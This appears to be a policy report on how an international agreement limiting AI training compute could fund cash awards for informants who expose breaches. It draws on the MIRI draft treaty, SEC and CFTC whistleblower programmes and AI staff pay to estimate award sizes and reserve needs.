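# Funding rewards for people who report breaches of an international AI agreement

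## Why an AI treaty body may have no money for rewards

Informant reward programmes pay people who expose rule-breaking. The United States runs several, including one for securities fraud and one for tax evasion, and AI governance researchers have suggested something similar for a future international agreement to limit AI development. Nobody has set up such a scheme, so the evidence on how to pay for one comes from draft agreements, national programmes, treaties on other subjects and economic theory. Some of these sources are much more conclusive than others.

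An informant is a person who makes a report, usually an employee or contractor of the violator. An award, also called a bounty or reward, is the money an informant receives when the report exposes a breach. A party is a state that has joined the agreement. A penalty is a fine or other sum that a violator must pay.

In the national model, an agency fines a firm and pays the informant a share of the fine. At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the share is 10 to 30 per cent, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The fine funds the award, so nobody has to find the money in advance.

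An international organisation that cannot fine anyone has nothing to share out in this way.

### What an agreement would forbid, and who would check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the fullest public draft of an AI treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Four researchers wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival.

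The draft's central rule limits the computing used to train an AI model. Training is a long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers, and its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion steps. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site inspectors from the United States and China, and smaller runs need no permission. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so repeating that run would breach the agreement.

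A firm could get around a limit on training in two ways. It could gather chips in secret, so the draft requires any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit of measure; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility. It could also find better algorithms and get a more dangerous model from the same amount of computation, so the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

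A treaty body is the international organisation that runs an agreement and checks whether the parties comply, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The MIRI draft splits this work between two organs. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers of chips, coordinates monitoring and maintains channels for confidential reports. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, sits above the technical body. It appoints the technical body's head, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspected sites and decides whether a party has broken the rules. Neither organ has its own courts or police, and the state where a firm operates is responsible for enforcement against that firm.

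### Why inspectors need insiders

Small data centres are harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues rate eleven methods by how much they would help one state locate chips in another. They rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for clusters of 10,000 H100s or more and somewhat useful at 1,000; below that, the images do not appear in the chart. Whistleblower programmes rate as very useful at every size down to sixteen chips, but only somewhat useful for finding chips in a state's own territory. These ratings are the judgements of four people, not measurements, but the pattern makes sense because domestic police can demand sales records and search buildings whenever they like, and foreign inspectors cannot.

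Baker and colleagues gauge the number of potential insiders from published credits, which list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (without Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The credits probably leave out many people who would notice an illegal project, such as the crews that build and maintain the data centre. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. The other three depend on chips and sensors that engineers have yet to perfect. Insiders can also expose tampering with those devices, because people have to carry it out.

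It is uncertain how well this would work, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A government can staff a secret project with a few loyal people and watch them closely. AI systems may also do so much of the engineering that few people are left who could report anything. Employees have no safe way to send a message if they are under video surveillance and their employer may have compromised their computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that firms send relevant staff on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control, so that an informant's visit would look like everyone else's.

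Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Inspectors could interview a good fraction of a group that small. But an informant may be one of only a dozen people who could have known about a breach, so anonymity would do little to hide them. Anyone who reports under those conditions risks their career and possibly much more, which is the argument for offering an award as well as protection.

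### Where money appears in the MIRI draft

The treaty body has one source of income. Under Article III(5), the members of the Executive Council fund its regular budget through assessed contributions, which are compulsory and follow a scale that the Council sets. At the start, only the United States and China pay, and either can block a budget because the Council decides by consensus. The clause does not require other parties or AI firms to contribute.

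Article IX requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency that imposes penalties on people and organisations within its borders, in proportion to the violation and severe enough to deter. The article does not mention fines. Prison sentences might satisfy it just as well, and the precedent in the commentary, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, provides for both. The penalty clause covers only restricted research. If a firm carries out an illegal training run or hides a cluster, its state must put a stop to it, but nothing in the draft obliges the state to fine the firm. If a state does collect a fine, that state's own law determines where the money goes, and no clause in the draft passes any of it to the treaty body.

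Against a party, as opposed to a firm, the treaty body's powers are those of Article XI(3). Once the Council has found a violation, it can do four things:

- require more monitoring, or restrictions on the party's AI activities;
- require the party to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions, meaning trade or diplomatic measures by other states;
- recommend "Protective Actions", a term that covers everything from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres.

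The clause gives examples of what the Council's actions "may include", and none of them is a fine. Because these are only examples, the Council could in theory add fines, but only by consensus. When the violator is an American or Chinese laboratory, its own government holds one of the two votes.

The surrendered hardware is the nearest thing to revenue in the text. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, roughly $31,000 a chip, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have cost more than $300 million new. But no article makes the treaty body the owner of such chips or allows it to sell them, and they lose their value within a few years. Article XII, on Protective Actions, lists "asset restrictions" among the milder steps that should come first. These would not raise money either, because a government that freezes a bank account does not acquire the money in it.

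Article X, where one would expect to find awards, establishes "protections, incentives, and assistance" for people who report actual, attempted or planned violations in good faith. Parties must prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution and other retaliation, and contracts that would forbid a report are void. The treaty body and the parties keep informants' identities secret, and the parties offer asylum to informants and their families. These protections go further than those in nuclear agreements. Scher and colleagues point out that informants under nuclear agreements have no protection from a hostile government unless that country's own law provides it. Mistreating an informant is itself a violation, but it is handled under Article XI, so even an imprisoned informant has no claim to compensation under the agreement.

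Article X does not mention payments to informants, which come up only in the commentary. In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues suggest that states could offer informants asylum and financial incentives. In their notes on Article X, they worry that such incentives could look like paying citizens to defect. In both places, the payments would come from states, and each state could choose whether to offer them.

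They also expect some informants to come forward without money. They argue that states would sign such an agreement only if alarm about AI had become widespread, and people inside a secret project might then be alarmed too. This argument has some merit, but a government that wanted to cheat would recruit people who were not alarmed or who badly needed the salary. An award might persuade some of them to report a breach who would not do so out of conscience.

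The companion website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a variant of the MIRI draft. In Article X of the variant, the treaty body is called ISIA, and a majority of the Council can approve an inspection, whereas the MIRI draft requires consensus. The promise to informants is almost word for word the same, again without a payment.

The treaty body in this draft has no income from fines, so it could pay an award only from its regular budget. At the outset, that budget would come from the contributions of the two governments whose laboratories an informant is most likely to expose.

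### Other proposals, and the state of negotiations

Baker and colleagues also list financial rewards among several measures that could make staff readier to report a violation, alongside training, hiring practices, safety culture and asylum. They cite three American reward programmes, run by the SEC, the Internal Revenue Service and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. They recognise the risk that employees would invent accusations for money, and one remedy they suggest is to pay only when somebody can confirm the allegation independently. That would broadly determine when an award is due, but in their discussion of whistleblower programmes they do not say who would pay it. All three American agencies are backed by a state's power to collect money, and an international inspectorate would not gain that power by copying their programmes.

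Another survey of verification methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. Its summary pairs them with asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, but does not mention payment.

Governments were still some way from any agreement of this kind in late 2026. On 15 November the US State Department announced a declaration with nine partner countries, but according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it concerns the security of AI supply chains, not limits on AI development. (VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, calls AI "SI", for superintelligence.) A system for the United States and China to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating. The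 two countries' presidents met in Shenzhen that week and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

Talks on autonomous weapons moved no faster. On 21 November, 128 states agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, but *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that rules can constrain frontier AI development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The MIRI draft remains the most useful text for testing ideas about funding,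 because it is specific enough to show where the money would run out. Its drafters wrote in 2025 that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

### Five test cases

Whether there is money for an award depends on who broke the rules and what happened afterward. Five cases, illustrated with invented examples, cover most of the possibilities.

- Case A is a solvent firm that its own state fines. A developer with large revenues trains a model above the limit, an engineer reports it, and the national agency collects a fine. National programmes deal with this situation already. The money is there, though it sits in a national treasury and not with the treaty body.
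- Case B is a firm that cannot pay. A start-up spends everything its investors gave it on renting chips for the illegal run. The agency orders a penalty and recovers little or nothing.
- Case C is a government laboratory, or a firm that its state refuses to punish. A ministry runs the secret project itself or shields the company that does. The only authority with the power to impose a fine is then the violator or its protector.
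- Case D is a report that stops a breach before it happens. A technician learns of plans for a hidden cluster and reports them, and inspectors arrive before the chips do. Article X covers the technician, since attempts and plans count as well as completed violations. No penalty follows, even though this is the best result that the agreement could hope for.
- Case E is a breach in a state outside the agreement. A laboratory there cannot violate rules that its government never accepted, but Article X also protects people who report other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so an informant could still qualify. Article XII would let parties go as far as sabotage or military strikes against the laboratory. In the ordinary course of things, none of them could make it pay a fine.

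## How much money must be ready

Claims for awards under an AI agreement would be rare and large, so an income of $2 million a year might cover their average cost and still leave the first informant unpaid. The report must therefore estimate the amount needed before comparing funding sources. That amount depends on how much one informant must receive for a report to be worth making, and on how many informants might claim within a few years of each other. Nobody has data on either for an AI treaty, but companies and newspapers have published a good deal about what AI staff earn, and the rest can be calculated from stated assumptions.

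### What an AI employee gives up by reporting

An informant at a leading AI laboratory loses a salary and, usually, a larger sum in shares. These companies pay staff partly in shares or options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that vest, meaning they become the employee's property in instalments over several years. An employee who leaves normally forfeits whatever has not yet vested.

OpenAI's British subsidiary, which has to publish accounts, employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a cost of about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). The breakdown in Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) works out to roughly £0.8 million in wages and £1.5 million in equity per person. Across the whole company, which then had about 4,000 staff, stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee, according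 to the Wall Street Journal figure cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

Those figures cover one year's pay, but an informant forfeits several years of unvested grants at once. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that its outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June, after subtracting what holders would pay to exercise them, and that $50.1 billion of this had vested. The remaining $48.1 billion, spread over 5,300 staff, is about $9 million each. The typical employee probably has much less, since the company had only about 940 staff at the end of 2024 and the early ones are likely to hold most of the options. But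 the $9 million leaves out restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of their cost, and most of them vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

The loss depends on the share price. In April some Anthropic staff could sell shares at $25.91, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* uses an assumed listing price of $74. For example, an employee with 200,000 unvested options at the average exercise price of $2.89 would have $4.6 million at stake at the first price and $14.2 million at the second. A dollar figure in a treaty could go out of date within a year, so a multiple of the informant's recent pay would be safer.

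Vested shares are also at risk, because news of a confirmed breach would probably lower the firm's value. Many Anthropic staff face limits on how fast they can sell after the listing, according to the company's filing. For illustration, if a report cut the share price by a fifth, an employee with $9 million in vested shares would lose another $1.8 million.

Informants also risk their careers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known informants from 15 industries, in cases dating from 1978 to 2020. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent of them and helped those of 17 to 30 per cent; the ranges reflect gaps in the record. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker expect the personal harm to be especially severe in AI, where careers are lucrative and researchers at rival firms tend to know each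 other.

Legal fees and the cost of moving a family abroad are harder to estimate. As an illustration, a mid-career researcher might lose $4 million in forfeited shares, $2 million from two years without work, and $3 million from lower pay in the years after that, and spend $1 million on lawyers and relocation. The total is $10 million, the figure used below.

Some insiders would lose far more. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, held about 8.2 million options at the end of 2025 that he could not yet exercise, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the $17.66 share price in the same article, they were worth about $134 million, more than any plausible treaty fund could make up for. An electrician who wires a hidden cluster might lose a few hundred thousand dollars, so some people who know about a breach will cost much less to compensate.

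These losses are also those of people at lawful companies in 2026. Staff at a secret government laboratory may earn much less, but they could go to prison for reporting the laboratory, and money does little to make up for that.

### The smallest award that covers the loss

Call the informant's loss L and the award A. Let p be the chance that the informant gets the money, and d the discount for delay, meaning the value today of one dollar that arrives later. In purely financial terms, reporting is worthwhile only if

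A × p × d ≥ L

which makes the smallest sufficient award L ÷ (p × d). Economists call this a participation condition. At 5 per cent interest, d is about 0.82 for a four-year wait and 0.98 for six months.

Take the $10 million loss. An informant with an even chance of payment after four years needs an award of about $24 million. With a 90 per cent chance of payment after six months, about $11.4 million is enough. The informant loses the same amount in both cases, but a slow and doubtful scheme has to promise more than twice as much. Here are the four combinations, all illustrative:

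| Chance of payment | Paid after four years | Paid after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | $24.3 million | $20.5 million |
| 90 per cent | $13.5 million | $11.4 million |

Most of the saving comes from certainty, though speed matters more for people who are short of cash than for others. Someone with legal bills and no salary might discount the future at 15 per cent a year. At that rate, the slow, doubtful scheme needs $35 million and the prompt, reliable one needs $11.9 million.

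Even these figures understate the award the doubtful scheme would need, because they value a gamble at its average payoff, and few people treat their livelihood that way. As an illustration, suppose an informant has $12 million in total, would keep $2 million of it after reporting, and cares equally about each doubling of wealth, which is a standard way to model caution. Ignoring delay, a 90 per cent chance of payment would then require an award of $12.6 million, and a 50 per cent chance would require $70 million.

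A cash reserve solves only part of this problem. The chance p that an informant is paid is the product of three chances: that inspectors confirm the breach, that officials accept that the informant's report led to the finding, and that the money is then available. If inspectors can confirm only 60 per cent of true reports, p cannot exceed 0.6 however large the reserve is, and the necessary award is about $17 million even if it is paid in six months. A treaty body that wants to spend less on awards might therefore do better to spend more on inspectors.

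Awards under the American programmes can be far from certain or prompt. In the 2025 fiscal year the SEC made awards to 48 people and denied the claims of 275, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That success rate of 15 per cent understates the chances of an engineer with documents, because people whose tips had nothing to do with the case also file claims. But in one case the SEC paid nothing to an informant who had helped substantially, because it had collected nothing from the violator.

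The wait can be longer than the four years in the example. The informant behind the CFTC's largest award gave the authorities information in 2012, and the award came in October 2021, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Awards Record $200 Million To Whistleblower* (2021). Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Awards Whistleblower Almost $200 Million* reports that CFTC staff at first recommended denying the claim. With a nine-year wait and an even chance of being paid, it would take a $31 million award to offset a $10 million loss.

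By the same formula, each dollar that protection takes off L saves $1.14 in awards under the prompt scheme and $2.43 under the slow one. The asylum and anti-retaliation clauses in the MIRI draft therefore reduce the money needed for awards, if states honour them. Beri and Baker also suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreigners who help its law enforcement, for AI informants abroad.

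### A reserve for two awards

Valid claims should be rare, since most years would pass without anyone exposing a major breach. If one valid claim arrives every five years on average, and claims are independent of each other, the number of claims follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k claims in a period that averages m is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!. For a five-year period, m is one, so the chance is 37 per cent for no claims, 37 per cent for one claim and 18 per cent for two. The chance of two or more claims is 26 per cent, and the chance of three or more is 8 per cent.

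A reserve that can pay two awards is therefore enough in 92 per cent of five-year periods, even if nobody adds to it. At $11.4 million per award, that reserve is about $23 million. If the scheme is slow and doubtful, the same cover requires $49 million.

The average cost is much lower, at about $2.3 million a year. A reserve of $23 million would cover ten years at that average, and in more than a third of five-year periods the body would spend none of it. Governments and firms that pay into the fund will notice when it goes unused, and some will want their money back.

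Refilling the fund quickly makes the reserve much safer. If the treaty body could restore the full $23 million at the end of each year, the money would run short only when three claims arrived within one year, which happens in about 0.1 per cent of years.

The assumption of one claim in five years is the weakest part of the calculation, because a threshold as low as the MIRI draft's sixteen chips makes the number of possible violators large. If valid claims averaged two every five years, a reserve for two awards would be enough only 68 per cent of the time, and the fund would need enough for four awards, or about $46 million, to cover all claims more than 92 per cent of the time.

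Claims may also arrive together, because a hidden training run might employ dozens of people, and once one of them reports it, others may follow. Paying three engineers from the same project $11.4 million each would take about $34 million, more than the reserve can cover. Splitting one award would give each of them $3.8 million, which may be too little to persuade an engineer who expects to share. Paying the full amount to the first person whose report inspectors can confirm, and much less to later ones, would limit the total and encourage people to report quickly. But it would underpay a second informant whose evidence settled the case.

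Small breaches need smaller awards. Beri and Baker argue that an award should always be less than the penalty, because otherwise an informant and a violator could stage an offence, pay the penalty and split what is left. In a treaty without fines, the violator's other losses must exceed the award instead. A cluster of seventeen H100s would cost about $530,000 at 2025 prices. Two partners could hide one, have one partner report the other, and share $11.4 million, unless the threat of prison deterred the partner who took the blame. The full award therefore makes sense only when the violator would lose something worth far more than the award, such as a cluster of 10,000 chips. People who report small clusters will rarely be researchers with $10 million to lose, so a lower award may still cover their loss.

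### How this compares with awards that agencies have paid

The SEC and CFTC pay a share of the money they collect, so their awards depend on the size of the penalty, not on what the informant lost. The SEC announced its largest award, nearly $279 million, in May 2023; the previous record was $114 million (SEC 2023). The CFTC's largest award, nearly $200 million in 2021, brought its total since 2014 to just over $300 million (CFTC 2021). Its 26 earlier awards averaged about $4.7 million, based on figures in the National Law Review.

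Most awards are far smaller than these. By August of fiscal year 2026, the SEC had awarded about $88 million that year, nearly 90 per cent of it to three people (Wang, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, 2026). Fourteen people had received less than $500,000 each. In March, three informants shared about $570,000 (Legal 500, *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding*, 2026).

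Wang's article gives an average of about $3.3 million in 2026, up from $1.25 million in 2025, which does not fit the "historic low" in its title. For the full year, Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports more than $158 million for 65 people, or about $2.4 million each. The average has fallen since 2023, when it was $8.8 million, but the $279 million award made up nearly half of that year's total. Without it, the 2023 average would have been about $4.8 million.

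The CFTC's awards are just as uneven. *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reports a total that happens to match the SEC's and averages more than $10 million per award. Two months later, the agency divided just over $11 million among 14 people, or about $0.8 million each, according to *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (Claims Journal, 2026).

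For an AI researcher with even odds of an award and a four-year wait, the SEC's average award of $2.4 million is worth about $1 million on the day of the report, a tenth of the illustrative loss. At the other extreme, a single award of $279 million is twelve times a $23 million reserve. If a treaty fund promised informants a share of penalties, its managers could not know how much to keep in reserve. Awards would need a fixed amount or a ceiling, based on what informants lose.

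### What 30 cases suggest about money and conscience

Money appeared to be one of the motives in 8 of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied. Moral motives appeared in at least 26. Money may have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

These 30 cases are not evidence that small awards would be enough. Only four of the 30 people used a legal channel that could have paid them, so most of the others had little money to gain by reporting. Beri and Baker also point out that their sample contains only people who reported successfully, most of them famous. It therefore leaves out the people awards are meant to help, those who stayed silent because they could not afford to speak.

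They recommend that AI insiders receive a larger share than the 10 to 30 per cent that the SEC and CFTC pay, unless the penalties are high enough to make up the difference. To fund the $11.4 million award, a penalty would have to be $38 million at 30 per cent, or $114 million at 10 per cent. If the penalty were below $38 million, an informant with $10 million to lose would need more than 30 per cent of it, even if payment were prompt and nearly certain.

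Large awards could crowd out moral motives: people who would have reported because it was right may feel cheapened by an offer of money and stay silent. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting and conclude that the benefits probably outweigh this harm. Crowding out matters less for the size of the reserve than one might expect. Suppose an informant stands to lose $10 million by reporting, and a clear conscience is worth $4 million to them. The award has to cover only the remaining $6 million, and $6.8 million is enough in the prompt scheme. If the offer of money halves the value of conscience, the necessary award rises to $9.1 million, and if it removes that value entirely, to $11.4 million. Crowding out cannot raise the award further, because the $11.4 million figure already assumes an informant with no moral motive.

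Stigma could raise L if neighbours and future employers see the informant as a paid traitor. Letting informants refuse the money or direct it to a charity might help a little.

Crowding out does count against small awards. Suppose an engineer would lose $10 million by reporting, but values following her conscience at $10.5 million, so she would report without an award. If an offer of $1 million halves the value she places on following her conscience, her reasons to report are worth only about $6.1 million in total, and she stays silent. An offer of $11.4 million would have been enough for her to report. By August 2026, only six SEC awards that year had exceeded $1 million.

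## How national programmes pay awards from penalties

The SEC's programme is the best documented of the American programmes that pay awards out of penalties. The CFTC's works similarly, and a bill the US Senate passed in 2026 would extend the model to AI chip smuggling. In all three, the award is a percentage of what the violator has actually paid. An agency that follows this rule rarely owes more than it has collected, but an informant gets nothing if the violator doesn't pay.

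### From a report to a payment at the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform law, directs the SEC to pay people who voluntarily give it original information about securities violations. Information is original if it comes from the informant's own knowledge or analysis, and it is given voluntarily if the informant came forward before the SEC asked.

The information must lead to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. Both fines and illegal profits that the violator has to hand back count towards that total. After such a case, the SEC posts a notice, and people who think their reports contributed can claim an award. Staff make a preliminary recommendation, and the commission then issues a final order.

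Few reports lead to an award. In the fiscal year ending 30 September 2025, the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. That year, staff recommended awards in 82 preliminary decisions and denials in 114, and issued another 198 decisions through a faster summary procedure. The commission paid awards in 31 cases.

Informants in the same case share the 10 to 30 per cent. The SEC raises the percentage for important information or extensive help, and lowers it for people who delayed reporting or took part in the wrongdoing. In 2025, it reduced eight awards for delay and four for participation. Since December 2020, it has normally paid the full 30 per cent if that comes to $5 million or less and nothing counts against the informant. For example, if a court orders a firm to pay $15 million and the SEC collects $12 million, the informant would normally receive $3.6 million.

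For awards above $5 million, the SEC chooses the percentage case by case, but it may not go below 10 per cent or choose a lower percentage because the award would be large. It therefore cannot reduce an award to protect its reserves, and if it collected $3.2 billion in a single case, it would have to pay at least $320 million.

### Why the SEC pays from a common fund

The SEC pays every award from the Investor Protection Fund rather than giving the informant a share of the violator's payment. Dodd-Frank created the fund, and all its money comes from penalties on securities violators and the interest on them. The fund has its own audited accounts, according to *Financial Audit* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's auditor. The fund's only other use is a suggestion scheme for SEC employees, which cost $7,833 in 2025.

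Paying awards from a common fund has two advantages over paying them from a share of each fine. First, investors cheated by a firm can receive everything that the SEC recovers from it, because the informant's award comes out of penalties that other firms paid. Second, the fund can hold the money from a penalty until the SEC decides who deserves an award, which may take years. The SEC paid informants $170.2 million in 2025 but made only about $60 million in new awards that year. The other $110.3 million went to awards from earlier years, according to *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026) by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents employees.

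The SEC's fund paid out $170.2 million, but its balance fell by only $43 million, from $361.8 million to $318.5 million. The SEC subtracts an award from the balance when it grants the award rather than when it pays it, so it had already subtracted most of these payments. The fund also earned $16.2 million in interest, about a quarter of the cost of the year's new awards.

Hardly any of the money came from new penalties. Net deposits in 2025 were minus $0.7 million, although the SEC's headline total for payments ordered that year was $17.9 billion. The statute directs penalties into the fund only when its balance is below a set level. This keeps the fund from growing without limit in good years and lets it refill in bad ones, as long as the SEC keeps collecting.

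Congress still has some control over the money. The Budget Control Act of 2011, which limits federal spending, withheld $22 million of the fund's receipts in 2025 until the following year. The delay hardly matters for a fund of this size. But if a treaty fund's members could suspend the same amount, that would leave only about $1 million of the illustrative $23 million reserve for two awards calculated earlier.

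The fund does not protect informants from violators who cannot pay. On 30 September 2025, the SEC decided the claim mentioned earlier, in which a helpful informant got nothing because the violator had paid nothing. The fund ended its financial year that day with $318.5 million, easily enough for an award, but the law sets awards as a share of what the agency collects in the informant's own case.

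The SEC owes an informant an award only once it has collected a penalty. If an AI agreement copied that rule along with the SEC's fund, it could hold hundreds of millions of dollars in reserve and still leave informants unpaid when no penalty was collected.

### Income and awards from year to year

The SEC's awards do not rise and fall with its income. The table uses figures from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). From 2024 onwards, the amounts ordered are adjusted totals, which are much lower than the SEC's headline figures. For example, the 2026 total leaves out $235 million that the SEC treated as settled by payments in cases other authorities had brought.

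| Fiscal year | Payments ordered from violators | Awards to informants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.9 billion | about $600 million |
| 2024 | about $3.6 billion | $255 million |
| 2025 | about $2.7 billion | about $60 million |
| 2026 | about $860 million | about $158 million |

Between 2025 and 2026, the payments that the SEC ordered fell by about two thirds. Civil penalties, which exclude the profits that violators hand back, fell even faster, from a headline $7.2 billion to $343 million, according to Legal 500. The SEC's awards to informants more than doubled over the same period. Most awards in a given year are for reports on cases that the agency finished in earlier years, so a fall in penalties takes time to affect awards.

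The SEC published its awards for 2026 on 16 November. Smoak (2026), who writes for a law firm that represents informants, says in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the agency has become "more stingy" but is still strongly committed to the programme. The fall in the average award from about $5.4 million in 2024 to $2.4 million in 2026 partly supports this view, though one very large award can distort such averages, as it did in 2023.

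At the 2025 rate of new awards, the fund's closing balance would last about five years without new money. It would last two years at the 2026 rate and just over six months at the 2023 rate. A single award equal to the SEC's record of $279 million would use up 88 per cent of the balance.

The fund may already owe more than it holds. Outten & Golden (2026) reports that the SEC's probable liabilities for awards in fiscal 2025 were between $218 million and $655 million. That range is what one would expect if the SEC does not yet know whether it will pay 10 or 30 per cent on about $2.2 billion. If every award were at the top of the range, the fund would be about $336 million short, nearly as much as all the civil penalties the SEC obtained in 2026. That is unlikely to happen all at once, and the refill rule exists for such cases, but refilling the fund depends on the SEC continuing to collect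 large sums from new violators.

The SEC can rely on penalties to fund awards because it handles many cases. Even in 2026, when its total was the lowest in decades, it brought 348 enforcement actions, enough for its fund to absorb any one violator's failure to pay. An AI agreement might have one confirmed breach in five years, so a fund that relied on penalties would be about as unreliable as the individual violators.

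### The CFTC's programme

Dodd-Frank also created the programme of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives. Since its first award in 2014, the CFTC has awarded more than $580 million in cases with over $5.1 billion in penalties, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026). The awards equal about 11 per cent of the penalties, close to the legal minimum of 10 per cent.

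The average is probably low because of a few enormous cases in which even 10 per cent is a great deal of money. Most informants should do better under a rule that took effect on 16 October 2026. Like the SEC, the CFTC will now presume that an informant deserves the full 30 per cent when the agency has collected up to about $16.7 million. National Law Review's *CFTC Final Rule Establishes 30% Presumption for Some Whistleblower Awards* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 82 per cent of successful claims to qualify. Staff will spend less time working out percentages, which should make payment faster and more predictable. Informants would then need a smaller award to persuade them to report.

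The CFTC's awards also come in bursts. Three days after approving the new rule, the agency announced ten awards totalling more than $150 million, about a quarter of everything it has awarded since 2014. A fund that stops taking in penalties at a fixed balance can cover such a burst only if that balance is high enough or new penalties arrive first.

### A bill to reward reports of smuggled AI chips

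The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, is the closest thing in American legislation to an AI reward programme. At that point, it still needed a House vote and the president's signature. The bill concerns export controls, the rules on what American companies may sell abroad, and its findings single out the diversion of advanced AI chips to rival countries. The Commerce Department would run the programme because its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these rules.

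This subject is narrower than a treaty on AI development, but the informants would often be the same kind of people. A hidden data centre needs chips, and the freight agents, resellers and technicians who handle them could expose the project under either system.

Foreigners can claim under the bill. It excludes people on certain American blacklists, but an engineer whose employer is blacklisted could apparently still qualify. Informants may report anonymously through a lawyer, although the department may require their names before it pays. The department must decide within 60 days whether a report is credible and open an investigation if it is. It must also update the informant at least every 90 days.

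Officers who handle internal reports of wrongdoing, and employees of firms that carry out compliance checks or internal audits, are among the people most likely to know about smuggling, but they generally cannot receive an award for what they learn in those roles. There are exceptions if they reported the matter inside the firm and 120 days have passed, if they reasonably believed that the firm was obstructing an investigation, or if a report was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". The wording of the last exception fits investment fraud better than chip smuggling, which mainly harms national security.

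An informant who loses a job could sue the employer in an American court for reinstatement, twice the lost pay and legal costs. This would be of little use to someone who works for a smuggler abroad, and the bill does not offer visas or asylum.

The award is 10 to 30 per cent of the fine that the department collects. Joint informants split it equally. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill has no $1 million minimum, so even a small case can produce an award. But under the bill the department "may" pay, whereas Dodd-Frank requires the SEC to do so. An informant deciding whether to risk a career would have reason to expect a lower chance of payment because of that wording.

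A more serious gap is that the bill provides no award for seized goods. It describes the programme as a reward for information that leads to a fine or to the forfeiture of property, but its clause on awards covers only fines and sets the award as a percentage of the fine. For example, a warehouse worker's report might enable agents to seize 1,000 H100 chips, which would be worth about $31 million at 2025 prices. If the smuggler also pays a fine of $500,000, the worker's award is between $50,000 and $150,000. If the smuggler disappears and never pays, the worker gets nothing.

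The same problem affects reports that prevent an offence. The bill covers attempts and conspiracies, and its reporting portal is meant to take information about imminent chip exports. A technician whose report stops a shipment could therefore earn an award, but only if the department then fines somebody for the attempt.

### How the bill's fund would fill and empty

The bill would create an Export Compliance Accountability Fund within 90 days of becoming law. When a case starts from or depends on an informant's report, an amount equal to the whole fine would go into the fund. The informant would receive at most 30 per cent of that amount, leaving the rest for other purposes.

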